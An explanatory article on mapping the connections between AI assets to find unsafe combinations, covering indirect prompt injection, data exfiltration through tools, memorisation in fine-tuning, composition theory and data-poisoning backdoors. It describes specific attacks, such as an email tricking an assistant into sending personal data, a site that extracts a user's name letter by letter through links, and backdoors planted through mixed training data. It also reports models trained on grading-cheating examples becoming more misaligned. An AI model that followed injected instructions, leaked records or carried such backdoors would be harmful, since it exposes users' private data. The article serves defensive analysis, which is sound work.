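# Mapping the connections between AI assets for security and risk

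## What a map of AI assets shows that a list does not

An AI model is rarely used on its own. An organisation's AI assets include the model, the datasets that trained it, the prompt templates used with it (fixed text with a slot for the user's input), the document stores it searches, the tools it calls and the channels that carry its output to people. An inventory lists these assets, usually with an owner and a version for each. A map also records the connections between pairs of assets, such as "this dataset trained this model" or "this model can send email". The map is a graph, with assets as nodes and connections as edges.

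Some connections between AI assets form when a model is built. A dataset trains the model, another model filters that dataset or writes part of it, and a third grades the answers. These build-time connections affect the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for as long as the model is used. Run-time connections exist only while the system is working. They include the documents the model reads, the template that wraps the input, the tools the model can call, and the places its output goes. An administrator can cut a run-time connection by changing a setting, but that doesn't work for a build-time connection, where the surest remedy is to retrain the model without the offending data.

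Each connection on the map should include its direction, purpose, version, date and evidence, because a line alone gives little information. Direction is the way data moves, regardless of which side starts the exchange. A tool that fetches a web page needs an arrow each way because it brings text in and sends out the address it requests. Purpose distinguishes an archive that a model searches to answer questions from the same archive used as training material. Version and date identify which copy of the archive trained the model, such as the April copy, which someone would need to know to check whether it included a customer who joined in May. The evidence field records whether someone read the connection in a configuration file, saw it in a log or guessed it from a file name, so that a reader a year later can tell guesses from facts.

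### The support assistant

A company that uses a language model to help answer its customers might have an inventory of six assets: a public ticket form, an archive of customer records, a prompt template, the model, a screen that staff read and a tool that sends email. The company can connect these assets in at least two ways.

- Wiring A runs two separate sessions. In one, the model reads the ticket form and sends email. In the other, it reads the archive and writes to the staff screen.
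- Wiring B runs a single session, in which the model reads both the form and the archive, and sends email. (The staff screen stays in the inventory; this session just doesn't write to it.)

A product team would probably prefer Wiring B, because replies are better when they take account of the customer's history. But it could also let a stranger steal other customers' records. Anybody can fill in the form, and a stranger could follow a plausible complaint with a request for the assistant to look up another customer's address and recent orders and include them in its reply. If the model complies, the records are emailed to whatever address the stranger entered.

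Under wiring A, the same ticket never reaches the archive. The session that reads it has no customer records, and the session that has them never receives the ticket and can't send anything outside. A stranger might still get the first session to promise a refund, but the customer records would not leak. An auditor who compared the two inventories would find the same six assets in the same versions.

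The source of a path is the asset where data enters, and the sink is the asset where the data leaves or takes effect. An unsafe pathway is a chain or combination of connections that lets data or instructions reach a place a policy forbids. In wiring B, the form and the archive are both sources, the email tool is the sink, and the policy is that one customer's records never go to another. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) takes the attacker's side and defines a source as a way to influence the system and a sink as a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, and it states that an attack needs both. Reviewing one asset at a time therefore misses the problem, and theorists have proved in general terms that safe parts can combine unsafely.

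Drawing the map takes some care. Suppose it has a single node for the model. Wiring A then contains the edges archive → model and model → email tool, and anyone who follows the arrows will report a leak that doesn't exist. The fix is to give the model one node for each session and another for its weights, because the text of one session doesn't carry over into the next unless somebody stores it. Wiring A then looks like this:

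- ticket form → session 1 → email tool
- archive → session 2 → staff screen
- weights → session 1, and weights → session 2

The template also feeds every session, but that doesn't affect this comparison. The arrows from the archive lead to session 2 and the staff screen, and no further. In wiring B, they lead from the archive into the single session and then to the email tool.

### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

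The attack on wiring B is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in content that a model later reads as part of its task. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can leave the instructions in a web page, a document or an email and wait for someone else's model to retrieve them. They showed that text on a web page could steer Bing's chat assistant even when the visitor couldn't see the text. They also described a personal assistant that reads email, has access to personal data and sends email, which is wiring B with an inbox in place of the form.

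Prompt injection works because a language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The template, ticket and customer record are all part of that sequence, and the model can't reliably tell the company's instructions from the material it should work on. Greshake and colleagues therefore compare letting a model process untrusted text to running untrusted code.

The text doesn't have to look like an order, either. OpenAI reproduces a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that reads as a friendly follow-up email about restructuring documents. The email includes a request to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for deep research on the day's emails. According to OpenAI, filters that classify incoming text don't usually catch attacks this well developed, because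 spotting one is about as hard as spotting a lie.

An agent is a language model that calls tools and acts in several steps, and some agents are much easier to steal data from than others. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) named the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Wiring B combines all three in one session through the archive, the form and the email tool, while Wiring A never does.

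Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", aimed the warning at people who build agents from different makers' tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, encourages this mixing. Vendors can fix a hole in their own product, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave, but they can do nothing about combinations of tools that users assemble themselves.

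The ingredient people are most likely to overlook is a way for data to get out. Any tool that requests a web address can send data out inside the address, and so can an image that loads from an outside server. Willison's *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"* describes a case from July 2026 in the chat version of Anthropic's Claude, which had memories of the user's past conversations and a tool for reading web pages. To prevent leaks, Anthropic let the tool open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for every letter of the alphabet and a notice telling AI assistants to find their user's profile by clicking through the links. Claude spelled out the user's name one link at a time, and Paul's server could read it from the requests. The attack also obtained the user's home city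 and employer. Anthropic has since closed the hole by barring the tool from opening links inside fetched pages. An inventory would have listed the tool as something like "reads web pages", which doesn't show that it could also send data out.

Injections seldom succeed against the best models. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results on 1,804 attacks that the security firm Gray Swan selected from public contests. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of finding one that worked on Fable 5.1, compared with 24% to 53% for most frontier models from other companies. No attack worked on Fable 5.1 in the tool-use tasks, which are the closest to the support assistant. Willison reports that in an open challenge, 2,000 people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant that held a secret, and nobody extracted it.

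Tests with a fixed set of attacks make the defender look safer than it is, though. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios. It got through to Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 of them, and in 18 with Anthropic's extra detection switched on. Real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact target or make 200 attempts unnoticed but, as Anthropic notes, they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. So a complete trifecta on the map marks a place where theft is possible, and the choice of model has a large effect on how often it happens. A company that runs wiring B on a weaker model to save money faces a much greater risk than the drawing alone would suggest.

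### One training run later

Suppose the company keeps wiring A but fine-tunes the model on the archive, training it further on the company's own records so that replies sound better informed. The run-time connections stay the same, and the map gains a single edge, archive → weights. Because the weights feed both sessions, there is now a path archive → weights → session 1 → email tool. Session 1, which reads strangers' tickets, still can't open the archive, but it now has the whole trifecta because the model may have memorised parts of the archive and may repeat them to anyone who asks in the right way.

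The size of this leak depends on details that researchers are still working out. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) used about 26,000 German hospital discharge summaries to train models to write follow-up plans. Personal details appeared only in the input, not in the answers the models were learning to give. To test for leaks, they gave a model the 50 tokens that came before a name in a record, plus the name's first letter, and checked whether it could finish the name.

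With Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, correct completions rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after it, though the number of distinct names stayed at 15. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, correct completions fell from 83 to 48. The untuned models had presumably not been trained on these private records, so some of the correct completions in every count must be good guesses. This attacker also already has much of the record, which a stranger filling in a ticket form usually doesn't.

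*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why such results vary. The researchers, all at OpenAI, planted invented records with known secret codes in fine-tuning data. The code was always in the answer that the model had to learn, but only sometimes in the input too. When it was in both, the model learned to copy it and could hardly recall it once the researchers removed it from the input, even after many repetitions. When the code was only in the answer, the model had to memorise it to answer correctly, and recall could become reliable.

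In one run on the small model Qwen3-1.7B, which mixed planted codes that appeared between 2 and 64 times, the model could reproduce many of those that appeared only four times. How often the other codes appeared also mattered. Codes that appeared twice left a clear trace in that mixed run, but no trace above the baseline when every planted code appeared just twice. Codes that came late in training also tended to be memorized better than early ones.

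This affects the support assistant if the company trains it on old tickets, with the customer's record attached, and on the replies that staff wrote. An engineer who blanks out the account numbers in the input but forgets the replies would probably make memorisation worse than if they had left both alone. The edge "archive trained model" shows a reviewer that a leak is possible, but very little about its size. To judge the size, the reviewer would need the edge to record which fields were in the input, which were in the replies, and how often each customer record appeared in training.

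### Questions that a map answers

A list can show who owns a model, which licence covers a dataset or whether an old version is still in service. The harder questions require following the map's arrows, forward from an asset to what depends on it or backward to what feeds it. The answers below are for wiring A after the fine-tuning.

| Question | Search | Answer for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
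| What is affected if a dataset proves poisoned (someone tampered with it to make models misbehave)? | Forward from the dataset | With a poisoned archive: the weights, both sessions, the emails and the staff screen |
| Where did a person's data go? | Forward from the store that holds it | The staff screen, the weights and possibly outgoing email; deleting the archive entry doesn't change the weights |
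| Which outputs depend on a withdrawn model? | Forward from the model | Every email and every note on the staff screen |
| Which paths reach the outside? | Backward from each outward sink | The email tool draws on the ticket form, the template and, through the weights, the archive |

Dates and versions keep these searches from including unaffected assets. If the company fine-tuned the model in April and the tampering happened in June, the tampering did not affect the weights, and only the staff screen needs checking.

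The first question has come up before in ordinary software. When the Log4Shell flaw came to light in December 2021, the vulnerable component was a hidden dependency in more than 10 million software projects, according to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026). An organisation that listed only the packages it had chosen itself could easily have believed it was unaffected.

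### Where the idea comes from

Database engineers have long recorded where data came from and what people later made from it. This record, called data lineage, lets them trace a wrong figure in a report back to the table that caused it. The bill of materials comes from manufacturing. Zhang and colleagues follow its history from itemised weapon drawings in the First World War to SPDX, a 2011 format for describing software packages, and to a 2021 US executive order that required bills of materials for software sold to federal agencies. Formats with fields for models and datasets began to appear in 2023.

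Attack graphs come from network security. John Lambert's 2015 Microsoft essay, *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*, describes a shared server that hundreds of people log on to. An intruder on that server can collect their passwords, use two of them to take over two workstations, and so reach the administrators of the company's most valuable machine. Lambert advised drawing the graph and pruning its edges.

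In the same year, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) described a weakness that affects any such drawing. The paper, by Google engineers, warned of "undeclared consumers", systems that take a model's output as their own input, perhaps from a log file, without the knowledge of the people who run the model. Compilers can trace which code depends on which, but comparable tools for data were far less common. Sculley and colleagues observed that without access controls, engineers on a deadline will use whatever signal is most convenient. In the support assistant's case, someone in marketing might find the log of outgoing emails and train a sales model on it. Unless that person records the connection, a search forward from the archive will stop at the email tool and miss the sales model.

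## Theory: why safe parts can form an unsafe whole

The question of whether secure parts make a secure system is much older than AI agents. In the 1980s the US military wanted computers that could hold both secret and unclassified material, and theorists tried to define what it would mean for such a computer to prevent secret material from leaking. Much of the later work builds on noninterference, a property Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed in 1982. It requires that the actions of users with access to secret material not change what other users see.

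A machine satisfies noninterference if, for every possible sequence of inputs, removing the secret users' inputs doesn't change the outputs ordinary users see. In the support assistant, the customer archive corresponds to the secret user, and the stranger who fills in the ticket form is the ordinary user. The assistant would satisfy noninterference if the stranger got the same email, word for word, whatever the archive contained.

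This test only makes sense for a deterministic machine, where the same inputs always give the same outputs. When several programs run at once, small differences in timing can change the result. Daryl McCullough, a researcher at Odyssey Research Associates, therefore extended the definition. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) informally describes his version, called generalized noninterference. If some secret inputs are added to or deleted from any possible history of the machine, it must be possible to turn the result into a valid history by changing only the secret outputs. Ordinary users see the same thing in both histories, so they can't rule out any secret activity.

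### Two secure machines that leak together

*Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (McCullough, 1987) began a series of papers on what happens when secure machines are connected to each other. By 1990, McCullough had shown that the combined system can violate generalized noninterference even though each machine satisfies it.

*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report for the US Air Force that McCullough co-wrote, gives a small example using a closely related property called deducibility security. A system has this property if anything an ordinary user sees is consistent with every possible sequence of secret inputs.

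Machine A receives and sends secret messages and counts them all. At some point it publicly outputs "stop", then "odd" or "even" depending on the count. An observer learns nothing about the secret inputs, because the machine can send secret messages at any time, and one extra message would flip the answer. Machine B works the same way, except that it waits to receive "stop" from elsewhere.

The two machines are now connected so that each one's secret outputs become the other's secret inputs, and A's "stop" goes to B. Every message that passes between them adds one to both counts. If no secret message arrives from outside, the counts match, and both machines announce "odd" or both announce "even". If one does arrive from outside, only the machine that received it counts it, and the announcements differ. An observer who sees "odd" from one and "even" from the other knows that at least one secret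 message came from outside. Each machine was safe on its own because its random messages hid the inputs, but both machines now count the same random messages, so comparing the two announcements cancels them out.

In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean (1994) calculated how bad such a leak can be in McCullough's own example of the failure of generalized noninterference, which also has two machines that pass secret messages to each other. When a "cancel" signal comes, a machine that isn't holding a secret message announces "nothing to cancel" half the time, at random. McLean supposes that each machine, on its own, gets rid of its messages so fast that it is never holding one when the signal comes. The announcement then appears half the time whatever the secret users do, so the leak is exactly zero.

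Once the machines form a loop, a secret message keeps going round, and one of them is always holding it. Both machines output "nothing to cancel" at the same time in 25% of cases when the loop holds no secret message, but never when it holds one. McLean puts the capacity of this channel at about 0.17 bits per symbol, so a malicious program on the secret side could leak roughly one bit for every six symbols. That's slow, but fast enough to leak an encryption key, which is only a few hundred bits long.

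### What feedback has to do with it

McLean traced the failure to the feedback loop. Generalized noninterference still holds when one machine passes its output to another and gets nothing back, because the second machine only has to accept whatever the first one sends. In a loop, the second machine's replies must also match what the first machine goes on to receive, which makes many combined histories impossible. These include some innocent histories that an ordinary user could not otherwise have ruled out.

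McCullough conjectured that noninterference always composes without feedback, and Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved it. They also gave a method for connecting machines with feedback while preserving noninterference. In *How and why feedback composition fails*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1996) proved that feedback between two components is the only kind of connection that can break generalized noninterference, and worked out exactly when it does.

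An ordinary AI agent has feedback, because the model sends a request to a tool, reads the reply and uses it to decide on the next request. The theorem about systems without feedback therefore doesn't cover such an agent, though it might cover a fixed pipeline, such as one program that sorts tickets and passes them to another that files them.

McCullough's own remedy, described in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990), was to require a stricter property of each part, called restrictiveness. If every machine has this property, the connected system has it too, even when the connections form loops. In the odd-and-even example, a secret message that reaches machine B just before "stop" changes B's announcement, which restrictiveness forbids. It divides a machine's internal state into a part that ordinary users may learn about and a part that they may not, and requires that secret inputs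 never alter the first part.

More exactly, suppose two states look the same to an ordinary user. Inputs that look the same must leave the machine in states that still look the same, and whatever the machine can output from one state, it must be able to match from the other with outputs that look the same. (The machine must also accept any input at any time, so that nobody can learn anything from a refusal.)

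The proof that restrictiveness composes is short. Because machine A is restrictive, if it can send machine B a message from one state, it can send a message that looks the same from any lookalike state. B then receives a lookalike input and, because it is also restrictive, ends up in a lookalike state. The same argument applies to B's reply and to every message after it.

A more predictable version of a secure machine can be insecure. McLean points out that a machine that allows every possible behaviour reveals no secrets, because any public output can occur alongside any secret input. A version that always copies the secret input to the public output does only what the original could have done, so it would pass a functional test against the original specification, but it reveals the entire secret input. A company that swaps one component on its map for a "compatible" one can't assume that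 the old security argument still holds.

All of this theory fits language models badly. Generalized noninterference considers only which outputs are possible, not how likely they are. A model usually picks each token at random, and unless the operator cuts off the unlikely ones, every token has some chance of coming next. Any email could therefore have followed from any archive, so no email strictly rules out anything about the customer records. Nearly any assistant would satisfy this definition, including the single session in wiring B while it sent a customer's home address to a stranger. If the operator removes the randomness, the original definition applies, and the session fails it as soon as a record changes one word of a reply, as would nearly any assistant that uses the records. Asking which abilities come together in one place is cruder but more useful in practice.

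### Capabilities that combine

Cosimo Spera, of the company Minerva CQ, has built a formal framework for this question. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) treats each capability of a system, such as reading private records, as a node, and links the nodes with hyperarcs. An ordinary arrow runs from one node to another, but a hyperarc, written (S, T), runs from a set of capabilities S to a set T. It fires only when every capability in S is present, and then it adds every capability in T.

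The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything the system ends up with once no hyperarc can add anything more. A program computes it step by step:

- C₀ = A
- Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ together with every T whose S lies entirely within Cᵢ

The program stops when a step adds nothing. Each earlier step adds at least one capability, so there can't be more of those steps than there are capabilities. F is the set of forbidden capabilities. The starting set A is safe if its closure contains none of them, that is, if cl(A) ∩ F = ∅.

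Spera's theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The proof needs only three nodes and one hyperarc. The nodes are u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and the hyperarc is ({u₁, u₂}, {f}). The set {u₁} is safe because the hyperarc can't fire without u₂, so cl({u₁}) = {u₁}. The set {u₂} is safe for the same reason. But their union contains both preconditions, so the hyperarc fires and cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

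For the support assistant, the forbidden node is a leak of customer records. The hyperarc that leads to it, ({untrusted text, outside message, private records}, {leak}), has the three parts of the lethal trifecta as its preconditions. Fine-tuning the model on the archive adds another hyperarc, ({fine-tuned weights}, {private records}), because the weights may contain some of the records.

| Starting set | Step 1 adds | Step 2 adds | Safe? |
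|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text, outside message | Nothing | – | Yes |
| Private records | Nothing | – | Yes |
| The two sets above, combined | Leak | Nothing | No |
| Untrusted text, outside message, fine-tuned weights | Private records | Leak | No |

The first two rows are the two sessions of wiring A, and the third is wiring B. The last row is the session that reads strangers' tickets after the company has fine-tuned the model. Nobody gave that session access to the archive, but computing the closure reveals the leak in two steps.

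Capabilities belong in the same starting set only if data can pass between them. The company as a whole has all three parts of the trifecta even in wiring A. The reviewer therefore needs the map, which has a separate node for each session, to decide which capabilities to put in the same set.

The framework also has no direct way to represent a safeguard. Adding a capability can only make the closure larger, so it can never make an unsafe set safe. If the company has an employee approve each email, the reviewer has to change the rule rather than add an "approval" node, for example so that the leak requires the capability "outside message without approval".

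### What it costs to check

Computing a closure is fast. For each hyperarc, the program counts the preconditions that are still missing and lowers the count each time one is met. When the count reaches zero, the hyperarc fires. With n capabilities, m hyperarcs and at most k preconditions in each, the time grows no faster than n + mk, written O(n + mk). A company with 10,000 capabilities and 50,000 hyperarcs of up to three preconditions would need roughly 160,000 elementary steps. A laptop can do that in well under a second, so the company could repeat the check every time someone adds a tool.

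A reviewer might prefer to work out all the dangerous combinations once and keep a list. The list would only need the minimal unsafe sets, those that become safe if any one capability is removed. Every unsafe configuration contains at least one minimal unsafe set, so the reviewer could judge any new agent by checking whether its capabilities include one.

A fast method can decide whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set. It computes the closure of the whole set, then computes it again with each member left out in turn. The set is a minimal unsafe set if the first closure contains something forbidden and none of the others do. For the trifecta, that takes four runs. Spera states that this problem is coNP-complete, which would place it among problems with no known fast method. Because this method is fast, that claim can't be right unless P = NP.

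Spera bases the claim on a 1995 result about listing all such sets, and listing them really is hard, if only because there can be so many. Suppose a leak depends on ten conditions, and either of two tools can meet each one. There are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, minimal unsafe sets of tools. With 30 conditions there are more than a billion. Finding the smallest unsafe combination of tools is hard in general as well. (It includes the hitting set problem, a standard example of an NP-hard problem.)

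So someone checking a map should test the existing configuration and each proposed change to it, rather than try to list every bad combination in advance. Policies with only two or three preconditions, like the trifecta, are an exception, because the list stays manageable if few assets can supply each precondition.

A check that takes little compute can still give the wrong answer if a hyperarc is missing. Before the July 2026 attack on Claude, for example, a reviewer could easily have left out the rule "reads web pages, so can send data out". The closure would then have been computed correctly, but the system would have wrongly appeared safe.

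### How much of this is new

The idea that two harmless facts can together imply a harmful one is old in logic, and McCullough used machines to show something similar for security nearly 40 years before Spera. A hyperarc is a Horn clause, a rule of the form "if all of these hold, then that holds", and Spera calls this connection classical. Spera's own contribution is to show that the closure is exactly the set of facts that follow from the rules in the simplest form of Datalog, a database query language. An auditor can therefore use existing Datalog methods to compute the closure, update it after a small change and list which starting capabilities were enough to cause the leak.

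The theorem also doesn't prove that hyperarcs are necessary. Ordinary arrows can express "all of these together" if the graph has an extra node for the combination, with an arrow from each precondition and a note that the node counts as reached only when all of them are. Network security engineers have long used these extra nodes, called AND-nodes, in attack graphs. An intruder might need a vulnerable service, a network route to it and a valid password, and the AND-node for the break-in would have an arrow from each. An organisation that already keeps its map in a graph database could do the same, but its search would have to check that every precondition is met before continuing past an AND-node. A search that only follows arrows would continue after meeting one.

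Without AND-nodes or hyperarcs, a fixed set of ordinary arrows can't produce the failure in Spera's theorem, because anything reachable from two starting sets together is reachable from at least one of them alone. But people who build AI systems also add arrows. An engineer who changes wiring A to wiring B creates a path from the archive to the email tool, and even the most basic map shows that path.

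A reviewer can't conclude much from that path alone, though, because any assistant that emails customers about their own orders needs it. The danger comes from a third condition, a stranger's text in the same session. A search for paths from the archive to the outside would flag the harmless assistant along with the dangerous one. To separate them, a map needs some way to show that all three conditions hold together, whichever notation it uses.

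The theorem shows only that if harmful combinations exist, certifying each part separately can't rule them out, however carefully it is done. The proof assumes a hyperarc that leads from two harmless capabilities to a harmful one, so it isn't evidence that real systems contain such hyperarcs.

Spera illustrates the framework with a count of dependencies in 900 recorded traces of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks, ToolBench and TaskBench. This count is the closest thing to evidence in this line of work. In 42.6% of the traces, at least one step had a conjunctive dependency, which means it needed several earlier results together. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

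These figures describe how tasks are built. For example, an agent converting an invoice into euros needs both the amount and the exchange rate, which counts as a conjunctive dependency even though nothing about it is dangerous. The count used no forbidden set, so it doesn't show what share of the combinations would break a policy. An automatic rule identified most of the dependencies, and it may have counted too many or too few, even though two people who labelled a sample of the ToolBench traces by hand mostly agreed with each other. The figures do support the modest point that a map of agents' tools needs to represent "and", because conjunctive dependencies are common in agents' tasks.

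Theory can't establish how often safe parts combine unsafely. A single example proves that they can, even if no other exists. Measuring how often it happens requires examining real tools and configurations.

The closure also rests on the assumption that a model will do whatever its connections allow. In wiring B, the closure contains the leak whichever model the company uses, even though some models follow injected instructions far more often than others.

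## Experiments that change the connections and keep the parts

An experimenter can find out what a connection contributes by keeping the parts the same, changing how they are joined and comparing the results. Researchers have done this for several of the connections on a map of AI assets. Some joined skills that had each passed a security check. Others joined a harmless part to one they had tampered with, to see whether the damage would appear before the two were connected.

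### A dataset and the model that learns from it

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass a preference to another model through data that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

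Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student shared a base model, but not when they started from different random weights. They also gave a mathematical reason to expect this. If two models start from the same weights, then under certain conditions a training step that brings the student's answers closer to the teacher's on any data, even lists of numbers, also moves the student towards the teacher in general.

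Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the teacher and student models need to share in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They mainly used Pythia, a family of small open models with versions that differ in only one respect, such as the initial random weights or the order of the training data. Each student learned from the numbers of a teacher with an added preference, and a matching control student learned from the numbers of a model without one. The table shows how many students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, and the typical increase among those students.

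| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

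A shared base model makes the transfer much stronger, but it isn't strictly necessary. It gave no consistent advantage at all when Tang and colleagues used another common training method, in which the student writes text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next word. With that method, a fondness for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. (The teacher's probabilities can include animal names even when the text doesn't, and removing those names from the training signal reduced the transfer sharply.)

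Other researchers have found the effect fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the transfer was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Before training, 8.9% of the model's answers mentioned wolves. After training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, the share rose to 50.4% with the system prompt used in training, but only to 12.9% without it. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and a failure to transfer a more complicated idea, "AI is superior to humans".

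LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M. But that model is tiny, and their strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the student's general language ability had declined.

To show this risk, a map has to record which model wrote each dataset and which base model the teacher and student each came from. A dataset entry that reads "10,000 lists of numbers, no personal data" would be accurate but wouldn't reveal the risk. If a teacher turns out to have a flaw, a reviewer can follow the arrows from the teacher to its datasets and on to the students, starting with the students that share its base model. The other students are less urgent, but the results in the table are a reason not to clear them. Where nobody recorded the ancestry, researchers can sometimes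 reconstruct it.

### Two datasets in one training run

The effect of a dataset can also depend on what else is in the training run. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered in German. Then they added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on the mixture answered 72% of ordinary questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it didn't.

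This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, in this case a name. Neither dataset creates the backdoor alone. In training sets of 30,000 examples each, the rate of German answers was zero when all the lists were clean, 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and zero when all were poisoned. The extra training that comes with extra data doesn't explain the result, because the student still gave no German answers when Clarke and colleagues trained it on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture needed. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

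Their explanation is that the poisoned lists leave the student with two possible causes. Every one of them involves both a number task and the name Michael, so either could be what goes with German. The task is the more prominent of the two, so the student links German to the task, and the link doesn't show in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, which leaves only the name. Clarke and colleagues turn this into a formula for L, the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when the trigger is present:

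L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n꜀ the number of clean ones. The value q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poisoned data, to 1, for clean data that matches it in everything but the trigger and trait. Training tends to keep the student close to the original model, and a and c measure this tendency as a number of imaginary examples without the trait, a for the task and c for the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%.

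The constants are illustrative, so the closeness to the measured 72% doesn't prove the formula right. The formula correctly predicts that unrelated data won't help: the German answers disappeared when general instruction data replaced all the clean lists. But the formula doesn't explain why enough poison works without any clean data, as about 50,000 poisoned lists did in Gemma 3 4B.

The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning and with data other than numbers. One experiment used 600 examples in which a user named Michael asks for a bird and gets a bird name that fell out of use in the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples with other users and current bird names raised the share of answers to Michael in a 19th-century style from 8.1% to 71.9%. A model graded the answers, and the researchers found it lenient. In a small image classifier, certain clean images raised a backdoor's success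 rate from 9.8% to 60.5%, while the same number of other clean images lowered it to 6.2%.

A more worrying test used examples in which an assistant cheats on its grading, under a system prompt that tells it to care only about passing. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only a fifth of the examples showed cheating and the rest were ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate under the cheating prompt was 15.7%. Under the ordinary prompt it stayed at 4.5%, so a company that tested the model only in normal use would have missed the increase.

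In Spera's framework, this is a hyperarc with two preconditions, the poisoned data and the matching clean data. The quantities also matter, but a closure does not represent them. In one set-up, the student answered in German 33.6% of the time when all the clean data consisted of number lists. When general instruction data replaced half of those lists, the rate fell to 28.4% with one source of instruction data and to 10.4% with another.

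A map would therefore need a node for each training run, with an edge from every dataset used in the run, labeled with the number of examples. It should also record anything that distinguishes one dataset from the others, such as a name, a source tag or a system prompt. An audit that finds a dataset harmless applies only to the run in which it was tested, so the next team to mix that dataset with something else would have to test again.

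### A downloaded model and private data

Instead of training a language model from scratch, many companies download an open one and fine-tune it on their own data. This connects their private data to a model that a stranger made. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that a dishonest maker can exploit this connection. Before releasing the model, the maker trains it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating prompts from its training data. A customer then fine-tunes the model on private examples and puts it into service. The maker can now message the model like any other user and ask for the customer's prompts, without access to the customer's computers.

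The researchers tried this on four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and two sets of 5,000 fine-tuning examples. In the best case, they recovered 76.3% of the customer's prompts word for word, or 94.9% if the attacker also knew which words the prompts began with. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models without the tampering and gave them the same instruction. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, they recovered 9.1% of the prompts from the untampered model and 39.6% from the tampered one. The two did equally well on a standard test of general knowledge, so a customer who compared scores would have had no reason to suspect tampering.

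The attack depends on fine-tuning the model to predict the prompts in the examples as well as the answers, which several popular open-source tools did by default. This fits Schwarzschild and colleagues' finding that a model memorised planted codes when it had to produce them itself. Training only on the answers should remove the basis for this particular attack. Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,000 replies for each likely opening word, or roughly 100,000 requests for 50 words, so a company that limits or monitors requests would have a fair chance of noticing. Other defences did worse. Training for longer could make the leak larger, and adding noise during training to protect individual examples often made the model much less useful.

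Suppose the support assistant runs on a downloaded model that the company fine-tunes on old tickets. The map already has the path archive → weights → session 1 → email tool, but it lacks an edge from the downloaded model to the fine-tuned one, recording the publisher, the exact version and whether training covered the prompts. If the map starts at the company's fine-tuned model, it leaves out the publisher, the only party who knows the secret instruction.

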